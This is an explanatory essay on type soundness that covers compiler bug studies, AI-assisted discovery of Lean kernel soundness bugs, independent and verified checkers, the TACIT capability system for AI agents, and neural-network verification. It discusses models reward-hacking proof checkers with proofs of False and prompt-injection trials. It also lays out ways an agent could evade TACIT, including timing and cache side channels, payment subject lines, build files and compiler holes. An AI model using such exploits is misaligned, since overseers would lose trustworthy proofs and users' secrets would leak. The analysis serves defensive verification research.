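| Compilation was extremely slow | 7 | 2.2% |

The third row includes both soundness holes and cases where the compiler chose the wrong one of several methods with the same name. Chaliasos and colleagues give no separate figure for soundness, so we know only that soundness holes make up at most about a sixth of the sample.

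Most of the bugs were ordinary programming mistakes. In 204 cases the compiler's code had a faulty condition, a missing step or something similar, and another 67 involved a wrong algorithm or a wrong implementation of one. Only 36 came from the design of the language or compiler, where the compiler worked as intended but the design was flawed. For example, if a Kotlin program tested whether `x == A()`, the compiler treated `x` as having type `A` whenever the test succeeded. But Kotlin lets programmers redefine equality, so an object of a different type could pass the test. The designers fixed this by changing the compiler so that it no longer infers the type from the test when a program redefines equality.

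The programs that triggered the bugs had a median length of eight lines. More than half used generics or other forms of polymorphism, while only about 1% contained a loop. Half of the bugs took more than 24 days to fix and 15% took more than a year, partly because developers worried about breaking programs that relied on the old behaviour.

Reported bugs probably understate unsoundness, because programmers see an error message when a type checker rejects a correct program but may never notice when it accepts an incorrect one. The study also included only fixed bugs, which excludes any hole that stays open for years, like Rust's issue 25860. It sampled 80 bugs from each language, although the full collection had 1,601 for Kotlin and 246 for Groovy, so the overall percentages don't describe the full collection.

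### Bugs that programs find

Automated testing doesn't depend on users' complaints. As a trial, Chaliasos and colleagues wrote a program generator for Kotlin and Groovy, which found 28 unknown bugs in two months. *Finding Typing Compiler Bugs* (2022) presented their full version, Hephaestus. It generates a correct program, then either deletes type annotations that the compiler should be able to infer, in which case the compiler must still accept the program, or inserts an incompatible type, in which case the compiler must reject it. Hephaestus found 156 bugs in the Java, Kotlin and Groovy compilers, and developers confirmed 137 of them.

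*Enumerating Ill-Typed Programs for Testing Type Analyzers* (2026) introduces Eris, which concentrates on incorrect programs. Eris takes a correct program and systematically replaces one expression at a time with another of the wrong type. Type inference makes this difficult. If a program contains `val x = 5` and Eris changes the 5 to a piece of text, the compiler may infer that `x` is text, and the program may still be correct. Eris therefore looks at how the rest of the program uses `x` to find out which type `x` needs to have.

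Eris found 64 bugs in the Kotlin, Scala and Groovy compilers and the Checker Framework, a tool that looks for null errors in Java programs. In 51 of these, the compiler or checker accepted a program it should have rejected. The other 13 were crashes. Most of the 51 needed a complicated trigger, such as a particular pair of types deep inside an expression.

About 80% of the bugs Eris found broke soundness, against at most 17% in the sample of reported bugs. The gap reflects the search methods more than the compilers, because Eris feeds a compiler only incorrect programs and so can't discover that it rejects correct ones. Neither figure is a failure rate, since nobody knows how many bugs remain or how often programmers write code that triggers them. But Eris did find dozens of soundness bugs that years of use and earlier testing tools had not removed from mature compilers.

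Researchers can also search a design for soundness holes before anyone builds a compiler for it. Chandra and Bodik (2018), in *Bonsai*, start from a small executable model of a type checker and an interpreter. Their tool writes logical constraints describing a program that the checker accepts but that goes wrong when run, then solves them, in effect searching a huge number of small programs at once. Bonsai was the first automated tool to find a counterexample for Scala's null hole. But it can find such a hole only if the model includes null, which the models of Java's wildcards did not.

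### What a machine-checked proof removes

A proof assistant rejects any proof with a missing case or an invalid step, so none of the five false theorems could have got through one, barring bugs in the proof assistant itself. Two of the nine papers that Klein and colleagues tested already had machine-checked proofs, and the mistakes in them were outside those proofs. In one paper, the definitions were copied by hand into nearly three pages of figures, and a rule for `dswitch` ended up as a rule for `switch`. The other paper had Rocq proofs for all but one group of results, and both mistakes were in an example from that group.

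Software can prevent copying errors too. *Wasm SpecTec* (Breitner and Lindley, 2023) describes a language for writing WebAssembly's formal rules once and generating the specification documents from them.

A wrong definition is harder to catch. The POPLmark Challenge asked researchers to mechanise a standard set of proofs about a small language. Two of the solutions contain valid, machine-checked soundness proofs, but for a different language, in which functions receive their arguments unevaluated. The challenge specified that arguments are evaluated first. Klein and colleagues believe running a few example programs would have exposed the mistake quickly.

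Testing can also compare a model with the software it is supposed to describe, even when a proof is out of reach. Racket's implementation had more than 230,000 lines of C and assembly code, and nobody had formalised it. Klein and colleagues ran random programs both in a published Redex model of Racket's continuations and in Racket itself, and found five errors in the model and four in Racket. The four in Racket had survived a hand-written test suite and years of use, and even a correct proof about the model would not have removed them.

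## What happens when AI systems search for soundness holes?

Soundness bugs in proof assistants used to be rare. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, counts about one a decade in that system, and Stérin counts about one a year in Rocq. Both counts mostly cover a time when hardly anyone had much to gain from a proof of False, so few people looked for one. AI systems can now search a kernel for mistakes with little effort, and they write proofs too long for anyone to read.

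Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames such bugs on kernels that do too much. Isabelle's developers construct recursive functions and data structures from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but the code sits outside the kernel, so a mistake in it cannot produce a false theorem. Rocq and Lean handle both inside the kernel, and Paulson traces several Rocq bugs to its kernel's treatment of pattern matching and recursion.

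In March 2026, Stérin tried to find such bugs with AI. With hints from experts and about 72 hours of computing, Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. If each proof used a different bug, that is about seven years' worth of bugs at the old rate. Claude found none in Lean's official kernel and three in unofficial Lean checkers, which people use to double-check proofs. The hints for Rocq were better, so this is weak evidence that Lean's kernel was sounder. By the end of July, Lean's kernel was known to have holes too.

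### The Collatz "disproof"

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar, a developer of the verified prover Candle, published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof did not contain `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

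De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, gave the official account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released the corrected version the same day, according to The Lean Language Reference.

The bug involved nested data types, such as a tree in which every node holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel translates these types into a simpler form, and the translation dropped certain arguments before the kernel checked them. Ordinary source code could not exploit this, because another part of Lean checks the same arguments earlier. But Lean also allows metaprograms, which run while Lean processes a file and can pass definitions directly to the kernel.

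Nanoda did check those arguments, but it had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had reported that bug, and a fix was available by about 21 July. The disproof contained an expression that Lean's kernel never inspected and that the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these types was ported from the kernel.

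De Moura calls this an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's theory. The repair changed the checker without changing Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) refers to earlier work showing that this logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory is consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. A proof of False that followed Lean's rules would therefore show that this set theory is inconsistent too.

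Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug on 22 July, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) treats it as less serious, since a malicious metaprogram could exploit it only from inside the kernel's process, where cruder attacks were already possible. Users who suspect a proof are supposed to run comparator, a tool that exports the proof as plain data, checks it separately and compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. Comparator would stop a proof that exploited Hulin's bug, but not one that exploited Kumar's.

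### A month of kernel bugs

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's. Two of these could get past comparator unless the user also ran an external checker. The Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), dated 21 August, lists at least three more. The table shows how nanoda handled the bugs for which Lean's developers reported a result.

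| Bug in Lean's official kernel or runtime | Did nanoda stop the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked arguments in nested types (the Collatz case) | The current version did, but the old one did not |
| Bugs that Selsam's first search found | Yes, all of them |
| A faulty test for whether something is a proposition | No |
| Stored results of earlier comparisons, which made the answer depend on the order of the questions | Yes, in both exploits |
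| A counter in Lean's runtime that could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, because nanoda does not use that runtime |

An OpenAI agent wrote the two exploits for the stored comparisons. The faulty test for propositions had a second copy in another file, so the developers had to fix it twice.

That makes at least eight soundness bugs in a month, in a system that had seen very few in all the years before, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that the bugs were found so close together because models strong enough to find them had just become available. The kernel probably did not get worse that summer. Most of these bugs would have stayed hidden without the search, so the old rate of discovery mainly reflected how hard people were looking.

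### One in a million, ten million times

Suppose a checker has a hole that one attempt in a million hits by chance, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one hit in n attempts is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

A small group of users could work for years without noticing this hole, but a system that submits ten million proofs will almost certainly hit it.

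If a second checker has an independent hole that is just as hard to hit, a random attempt gets through both checkers about once in a trillion times. Ten million such attempts have only about a 0.001% chance of producing even one success. A second checker is therefore excellent protection against accidents.

But a capable searcher's attempts are not independent, because it can read the kernel's source code, start from old bug reports, and learn from a rejected attempt which check stopped it. Each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed, and a good hint can save millions of attempts. The searcher can also attack the two checkers separately. If it needs about a million attempts to find each hole, it needs about two million to find both, provided that one proof can exploit both holes, as the Collatz disproof did.

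The formula can also be too pessimistic. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so ten million attempts may include only a few thousand different ones. Estimating the danger therefore requires knowing how the search works as well as how many attempts it makes.

### More checkers or smaller kernels?

Paulson took the Collatz case as evidence against independent checkers. To allow rechecking, a system such as Lean has to store its proofs in full, which uses a lot of memory. He compares this to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, then finding that the spare doesn't start either. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He prefers a kernel that does less, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

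De Moura drew the opposite conclusion two days later. The disproof needed two different bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it, so he thinks independent checking still works if users keep their checkers current. He could also cite the cases Paulson was missing, since nanoda had caught all the bugs from Selsam's first search, although the people running those tests already knew the proofs were false. Three weeks later, however, the faulty test for propositions let a false proof past both the official kernel and nanoda.

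On this evidence, de Moura is right that a second checker helps, since nanoda rejected most of the false proofs. But we can't calculate how much it helps as if the checkers failed independently, because programmers who implement the same complicated rules can make the same mistake, and lean4lean inherited one by copying. Paulson's advice about small kernels is also good, but it would be hard to apply to the large body of mathematics already written in Lean.

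Some people proposed restricting metaprograms instead. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can bypass the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel therefore has to reject a bad definition wherever it comes from.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A verified kernel comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Mario Carneiro had been working towards one for years with lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the verification work had already exposed one soundness bug. In July 2026 the consistency proof still did not cover the kind of data type behind the Collatz bug. De Moura expects that anyone trying to finish the proof would have run into the bug.

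On 30 July, Breitner asked Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory. It handled a sizeable part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, but was too slow for practical use. He abandoned it and created con-leche, which doesn't need to justify each step because a single proof covers everything it can accept. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude implemented con-leche and proved it consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision.

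The theorem is that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, the collection has a model in set theory, where every type is interpreted as a set and every proof as a member of the right set. False corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. As recently as 2025, nobody had managed this for a logic in Lean's family. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads and executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

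The proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. It also doesn't cover bugs in the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on, and Lean's runtime had several that year. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. If a user runs both, a false proof can get through only if Lean's compiler or runtime and Rust's compiler or runtime both fail on it, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

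The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which makes the assurance circular. In principle, someone could have exploited a hole in the old kernel to fake the proof that certifies the new one. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because the holes from July were reachable only through metaprograms. Other checkers can also recheck the proof.

Levent Alpöge used these tools on 20 November 2026, when he released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several checkers had accepted the proof in an exported form that contains no runnable code, so a malicious metaprogram could not have interfered. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads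 and con-leche took just over three minutes on 64. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not yet support one of its types, so Sutherland had to use a newer con-leche.

Library size may become a problem. De Moura writes that Lean users are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines, and that rechecking whole libraries with external kernels will not scale that far.

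### What is left for people to check

Even with a verified kernel, someone still has to check the statement being proved. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had carefully vetted its statement in Mathlib and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to interpreting such code, warns that readers have to run some tests before they trust code written by AI, and that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. The guide, as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code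 is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and the code may be correct, but a reader who saw only that it passed Lean's checks could have wrongly concluded that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

In September 2026, two formal-methods practitioners bet $256 on whether human review would catch flaws in AI-generated Lean proofs, with the winnings going to charity. The pessimist wins if a flawed AI-generated proof that claims a significant result and passes comparator appears within a year, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time examining and discussing the proof. The flaw may be a subtle error in the statement or a bug in Lean.

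Both expect more soundness bugs and expect some AI system to exploit one. The pessimist, who has about eight years' experience in formal methods, argues that companies will train models on Lean proofs, that such training reliably produces cheating, and that the cheating will soon be too subtle for a cursory expert review to catch. His opponent, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for a living, thinks such cheating will be hard to hide. The kernel may accept a false proof, but people can also print the proof, convert it back into source code or trace how Lean processed it, and it has to look normal every time. The Collatz disproof failed such a test when someone wrote out its bad definition as ordinary source code and Lean rejected it.

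The optimist's argument is strong for small proofs. He worries most about an exploit buried in a huge one, since a language model can easily write 100 million lines. Reviewers of a proof that size will have to rely on software to decide where to look. He admits that his argument is also weaker for misleading statements, because the proof is then valid and shows no sign of tampering.

### Cheating that nobody asked for

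Selsam and his collaborators were looking for bugs in order to fix them. Kumar also knew that his disproof relied on a soundness hole, and he used it to promote a company that builds on Candle. A more worrying possibility is that a model trained to prove theorems learns to exploit a hole without anyone asking it to.

In such training, the model writes a proof and gets a reward if Lean accepts it. A single proof of False would solve every exercise. If the model finds one by luck, the reward makes the same behaviour more likely. Even if the model first found the hole through a one-in-a-million accident, it could come to use it routinely within the same training run.

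There is little evidence that this has happened with Lean. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. The pessimist in the bet is less sure, and asks whether OpenAI's models found all the bugs the company reported in deliberate searches or found some while cheating in training. Lean's developers describe Selsam's work as a deliberate search for bugs, but they do not explain how every bug was first found.

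Breitner's observation is reassuring about agents that people use in public, but he cannot see what happens inside a company's training runs. The companies could check by exporting the proofs that earned rewards, running them through con-leche, and closely examining any that the official kernel accepted but con-leche rejected.

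## Can a type system limit what an AI agent does?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by reading files, sending email or running commands. Most agents request one tool call at a time, but an agent can instead write a short program that uses several tools. A type checker can inspect that program before it runs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called TACIT that works this way. The agent submits Scala code, which runs only if it compiles. If it doesn't compile, the agent receives the error messages and can try again.

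TACIT is meant to keep secrets safe even when an attacker controls the agent. Attackers often use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. TACIT doesn't stop the model from following such instructions. Odersky and colleagues treat the model as potentially hostile and rely on the compiler to reject any code that would leak a secret.

### Permission as a value

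A capability is a value that grants access to something, such as a file or a network connection. Code without the capability for a file cannot write to that file. Older capability systems enforce this only while a program runs. Scala's experimental capture checking feature also records in a value's type which capabilities the value may use.

Suppose `f` is a capability for a file. The function `(s: String) => f.write(s)` has type `String ->{f} Unit`, which means it takes text, returns no useful result and may use `f`. The set in braces, `{f}`, is the function's capture set. A plain arrow, as in `String -> String`, means the capture set is empty, and programmers call such a function pure. A double arrow, as in `String => String`, means the function may use any capability.

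Capture sets also limit how long an agent can keep a capability. In TACIT, an agent that wants to use files has to do so inside a block:

```
val bad = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()    // tries to carry fs out of the block
}
```

The block returns a function that would read the file later, so the function's type has to mention `fs`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, so the type of `bad` cannot refer to it, and the compiler rejects the program.

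### Using a secret without revealing it

TACIT puts the contents of secret files in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can work on the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method.

```
trait Classified[+A]:
  def map[B](f: A -> B): Classified[B]    // the plain arrow demands a pure function

val secret = readClassified("api-key.txt")    // secret is a Classified[String]

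secret.map(s => s.toUpperCase)         // accepted
secret.map(s => { f.write(s); s })     // rejected: the function uses f
```

The function in the last line has type `String ->{f} String`, but `map` requires `String -> String`. The compiler doesn't drop `f` from the capture set, so it reports a type error and none of the code runs.

The function in the accepted line cannot leak the key. Writing a file, using the network and printing all require a capability, and this function has none. It can't get one from its argument, which is just text, and it can't create one. It can only compute a result, which `map` puts in a new `Classified` wrapper. If the agent prints the wrapper, the user sees the real contents on a separate channel, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

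This argument fails if code can hide a capability from the compiler. Several Scala features allow this, including unchecked casts and reflection, which lets a program look up methods by name while it runs. Agent code must therefore compile in safe mode, which forbids these features and allows global objects only if they are safe themselves.

An agent's task often requires understanding a secret document, not just capitalizing its text. TACIT lets the agent send the wrapped document to a second language model, which the user trusts and runs locally. The answer comes back wrapped, so the agent can produce a summary of a classified report without reading the report.

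### What the tests measured

Odersky and colleagues gave two models a software project with a directory of API keys and other secrets. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets outright or pretended to have authority to see them. They ran each model on all 131 trials with the wrapper and again without it, and counted a trial as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

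| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks with typed secrets, 131 trials | 0 | 0 |
| Leaks without typed secrets, 120 injection trials | 0 | 3 |
| Leaks without typed secrets, 11 malicious requests | 2 | 8 |
| Leak-free trials without typed secrets | 98.5% | 91.6% |

Zero leaks in 131 trials does not rule out a leak rate of about 2%, or 20 leaks in a thousand similar trials. If the true leak rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)¹³¹, which is still about 5% when p = 2.3%. The trials also reused the same tasks and injections, so they were not fully independent.

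Most of the trials also did little to test the type system. Judging by the runs without typed secrets, Claude would have leaked in only 2 of the 131 trials and MiniMax in 11. None of the attacks described in the paper targets a compiler bug. The most technical ones supply ready-made Scala code that reads the secret files directly, a case the wrapper is designed to handle.

The researchers also adapted AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection with tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel. They ran 963 attacks against each of two other models, and one attack succeeded. In that case, a user had asked the agent to book hotel A, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for hotel B in hotel A's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, and AgentDojo counted the mention of hotel B as a success for the attacker. Odersky and colleagues reply, correctly,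 that the type system did not fail, because the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. The user still read the attacker's recommendation.

Writing typed code had little effect on how well the agents did ordinary tasks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with normal tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five bugs.

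Other comparisons are less favourable. o4-mini completed 52.9% of AgentDojo's office tasks with TACIT and 81.4% with CaMeL, an earlier defence that labels untrusted data and tracks it while the program runs. The group behind TACIT later built a system in which a running program asks a model for code and checks that code before running it. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 customer service tasks this way and 90.0% with normal tool calls. They call the results "on par", which is hard to accept given the 14-point gap.

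### What has a machine-checked proof

The tests cannot establish that leaks never happen, so the general claim depends on the soundness of the type system. Zhao and colleagues write that in their own system "the guarantee is the host compiler's soundness", applied to code that a model wrote.

Researchers have proved soundness for several small languages with capture checking. *Tracking Captured Variables in Types* (2021) presents one with a soundness proof in Rocq. The design soon changed, and *A Mechanized Theory of the Box Calculus* (2023) notes that the later versions did not yet have machine-checked proofs. *What's in the Box* (2025), which Odersky and colleagues cite in support of TACIT, has Lean proofs of progress, preservation and scope safety for a small core language. A type-preserving translation connects this core to a language closer to Scala.

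The strongest result comes from *System Capybara* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, July 2026), which uses Lean to prove that a well-typed program in its core language touches only the memory cells that its types allow, so a program with read-only access leaves all existing memory unchanged. This is close to what `map` needs, but the language's only effects are on memory, so it has no files or network connections to leak data to.

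None of these proofs covers the language that agents write in. Xu and colleagues list classes, exceptions and variance among the features their formal languages leave out, and they have not proved that the Scala compiler implements their rules. Safe mode has no soundness proof, and Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to show that it provides the promised guarantees.

TACIT's guarantee is a conjecture about full Scala, well supported by theorems about much smaller languages. The soundness of Java's wildcards had the same status before 2016.

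### Scala's other features

Scala's soundness record is a reason for caution. The hole that Amin and Tate publicised depended on `null` belonging to every class type. Safe mode requires a compiler setting called explicit nulls, under which a string variable can hold null only if the programmer declares its type as `String | Null`. This blocks the null trick in agent code, but it also causes some of the errors that agents most often have to correct, such as returning null after a failed lookup.

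The more general risk is that capabilities could interact unsafely with Scala's type members, which led to the null hole. Nobody has yet proved that the two are safe together. The soundness proofs for DOT, which cover type members, don't include capabilities. The proofs for capture checking cover capabilities but omit selecting a member from an object, which Xu and colleagues leave to future work.

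Capture checking has already had one problematic interaction, with exceptions. Scala's `Try` runs a piece of code, catches any exception and stores it, and a later call to `get` throws the exception again. The library gave `Try` a type under which the result held no capabilities. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* that throwing an exception also requires a capability in this system. A stored exception could therefore use a capability that was missing from the result's type, even though `Try` doesn't keep the code it ran.

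The repair sorts capabilities into kinds, so the type of `Try` can now specify that the result keeps only those that control exceptions and similar jumps. Pham and colleagues used Lean to prove type safety for a core language with this addition. The mistake matters here because TACIT uses `Try` to contain exceptions from agent code. No one has reported a leak through this use of `Try`, and the version of TACIT for AgentDojo also hides the details of any exception thrown inside `map`.

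A soundness hole in capture checking could do more damage than the null hole did. Amin and Tate's program gave an integer the type `String`, but the JVM stopped it at the next cast. If an agent found a similar way to give a `String ->{f} String` function the type `String -> String`, no cast would fail, because capture sets exist only during compilation and both types are the same kind of function to the JVM. `map` would run the function, which would write the secret to the file.

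### What the types leave out

TACIT can let an agent run external programs from a list of permitted commands. The compiler doesn't check those programs, so Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. One of their examples of a safe command is `sbt`, Scala's build tool. That choice is questionable because `sbt` runs code in a project's build files without compiling it in safe mode. An agent that can edit those files could add code that reads a secret and prints it, unless a sandbox prevents it.

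An agent can also leak information through timing, which the researchers exclude from their guarantee. In the next example, `slow` is a pure function that takes ten seconds:

```
secret.map(s => if s.head < 'n' then slow(s) else s)
```

The compiler accepts this because the function uses no capabilities. But the agent can tell from the delay whether the secret starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet. With 128 questions of this kind, it could recover a 128-bit key.

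The trusted language model is another gap. Its type marks calls to it as free of side effects, so agent code may call it inside `map`. That is accurate only if the model keeps no record of the questions it receives. If it kept a history, an agent could send it a secret inside `map` and then retrieve the secret outside, where the answer is ordinary text. The people who run the model have to prevent this, because the compiler can't.

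The compiler is also in the trusted base. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". AI systems have helped find soundness bugs in Lean's much smaller kernel, so a capable agent could probably find some in the Scala compiler too. TACIT's error messages, which are meant for honest agents, would also help a dishonest agent search for these bugs.

### Code that the compiler takes on trust

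Some library code needs features that safe mode forbids. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents use it although the compiler has not checked that it is safe. This deliberate compromise resembles Rust's unsafe blocks, and Odersky and colleagues suggest that a proof in the style of RustBelt could justify it.

Their example is a cache that stores the results of a pure function. The cache changes memory, but they consider this harmless if nobody can observe the change. But an agent with a clock might. It could call a slow cached function on the secret inside `map`, then call the same function on a guess outside. A fast answer would mean the guess was right. Allowing the cache and ignoring timing are each reasonable, but together they let an agent test guesses about a secret.

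Another example in Scala's documentation is a mailer that agents may use because it asks the user to confirm each message. Yet Odersky and colleagues criticise confirmation requests in their introduction because people tire of them and stop paying attention. According to the documentation, a list inside the compiler also determines which parts of the standard library count as safe.

The AgentDojo version of TACIT seems to make a larger compromise. To pay a bill, the agent's code needs the account number, which is inside a `Classified` wrapper, so it has to call `sendMoney` inside `map`, where only pure functions are supposed to run. The published signature of `sendMoney` requires no capability, and according to the agents' instructions, side effects inside `map` happen immediately. If the compiler treats `sendMoney` as pure, an agent could put a secret in the subject line of a payment.

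### Actions and aims

TACIT limits only what an agent can do through the code it submits. It does not change or reveal the agent's goals.

TACIT works with existing agents such as Claude Code, which normally have their own tools for running commands and editing files. An agent that keeps those tools can bypass the type checker. In one SWE-bench configuration, the researchers removed every tool except TACIT, and anyone who wants the guarantee has to do the same.

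Even then, the agent can misuse whatever it is allowed to do. `sendMoney` takes a recipient and an amount, and the compiler accepts any text as the recipient and any number as the amount. In the banking tests, the wrapper helped by keeping the attacker's instructions from the agent, but that doesn't protect against an agent that would steal without being told to. Stricter types could, for instance, accept only recipients the user has approved, but somebody would have to think of each rule in advance.

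Checking actions at run time has the same limitation. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's permissions at each operation and tracks where labelled data may go. The system had no unauthorised effects in 119 test cases. It relies on the Python interpreter, the operating system and the people who approve requests, but not on the soundness of a type system. Zhang does not claim that it stops hostile text from changing an agent's plans, and the agent can still carry out a changed plan that needs only permitted operations.

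## Does a proof about a neural network hold for the network that runs?

TACIT checks the code that a language model writes but treats the model as a black box. Other researchers try to prove properties of the model directly. A neural network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and computes another list, such as a score for each possible label. It does this by multiplying, adding and applying a few simple functions, using parameters set during training. A neural-network verifier takes a trained network and a specification, and either proves that the network meets the specification, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

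### Proving something about every nearby input

Most specifications require robustness, which means that small changes to the input don't change the answer. For a network N, an input x and a small distance ε, the statement to prove is:

> For every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, N gives x′ the same label as x.

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs, for instance the largest change to any one pixel.

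The simplest proof method calculates with intervals instead of single numbers. This network has one input x, two neurons h1 and h2, and one output y:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, 1 − x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the specification requires y to be at least 0.9. Then h1 and h2 both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so y lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The lower bound is too low to prove the specification, although y is always 1. Whenever h1 goes up, h2 goes down by the same amount, but the intervals don't record this connection. The verifier can split the range in half and try x from 0.4 to 0.5. Now h1 lies between 0.4 and 0.5, h2 between 0.5 and 0.6, and y between 0.9 and 1.1. The other half gives the same bounds for y, which completes the proof.

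Each step applies a local rule, much like the typing rules of the toy language. If h1 lies in [a, b] and h2 lies in [c, d], then h1 + h2 lies in [a + c, b + d]. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that robustness can be read as a refinement type, meaning a type that also restricts which values are allowed. Like a type checker, interval bounds are sound but incomplete. A "complete" verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time, but it may take very long because the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks. The best tools use tighter bounds than plain intervals and split the problem many times.

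### How far the proofs reach

These tools compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools worked on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The participants vote on which problems to include, so this result is weak evidence about networks in general. The table shows some of the problems.

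| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | The label stays the same |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if no value changes by more than 1/255 |
| Sentence classifiers for chatbots | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a certain region gets the right label |
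| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The network never gives certain advice in certain situations |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | The system stays within a safe set of states |

The parameter counts can be misleading. VGG-16 contributed only 18 problems. The transformers share their basic design with language models, but they have only two or three layers and label only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. Another method, which requires less computation, bounds how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that researchers have recently applied this method to models with billions of parameters, but it proves only robustness.

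A robustness proof covers only inputs close to one particular input, which is far from proving that "the agent never chooses X". The ACAS Xu properties come closer. One of them is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, which forbids a particular choice across a whole class of situations. The controller problems go further still, because they concern entire runs. The tool has to show that one step from any state in the safe set leads to another state in the safe set, which is the same induction as preservation in a type soundness proof.

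But these controllers see at most six numbers, and the people who pose the problem supply the equations for how the system moves. A language agent reads thousands of words and acts through many runs of a huge network. The sentence classifiers show how much a proof about text can leave out. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the tiny network that reads those numbers. Nothing guarantees that a new paraphrase of a dangerous question will land inside the region that the proof covers. (Writing down which outcomes count as harmful is a further problem.)

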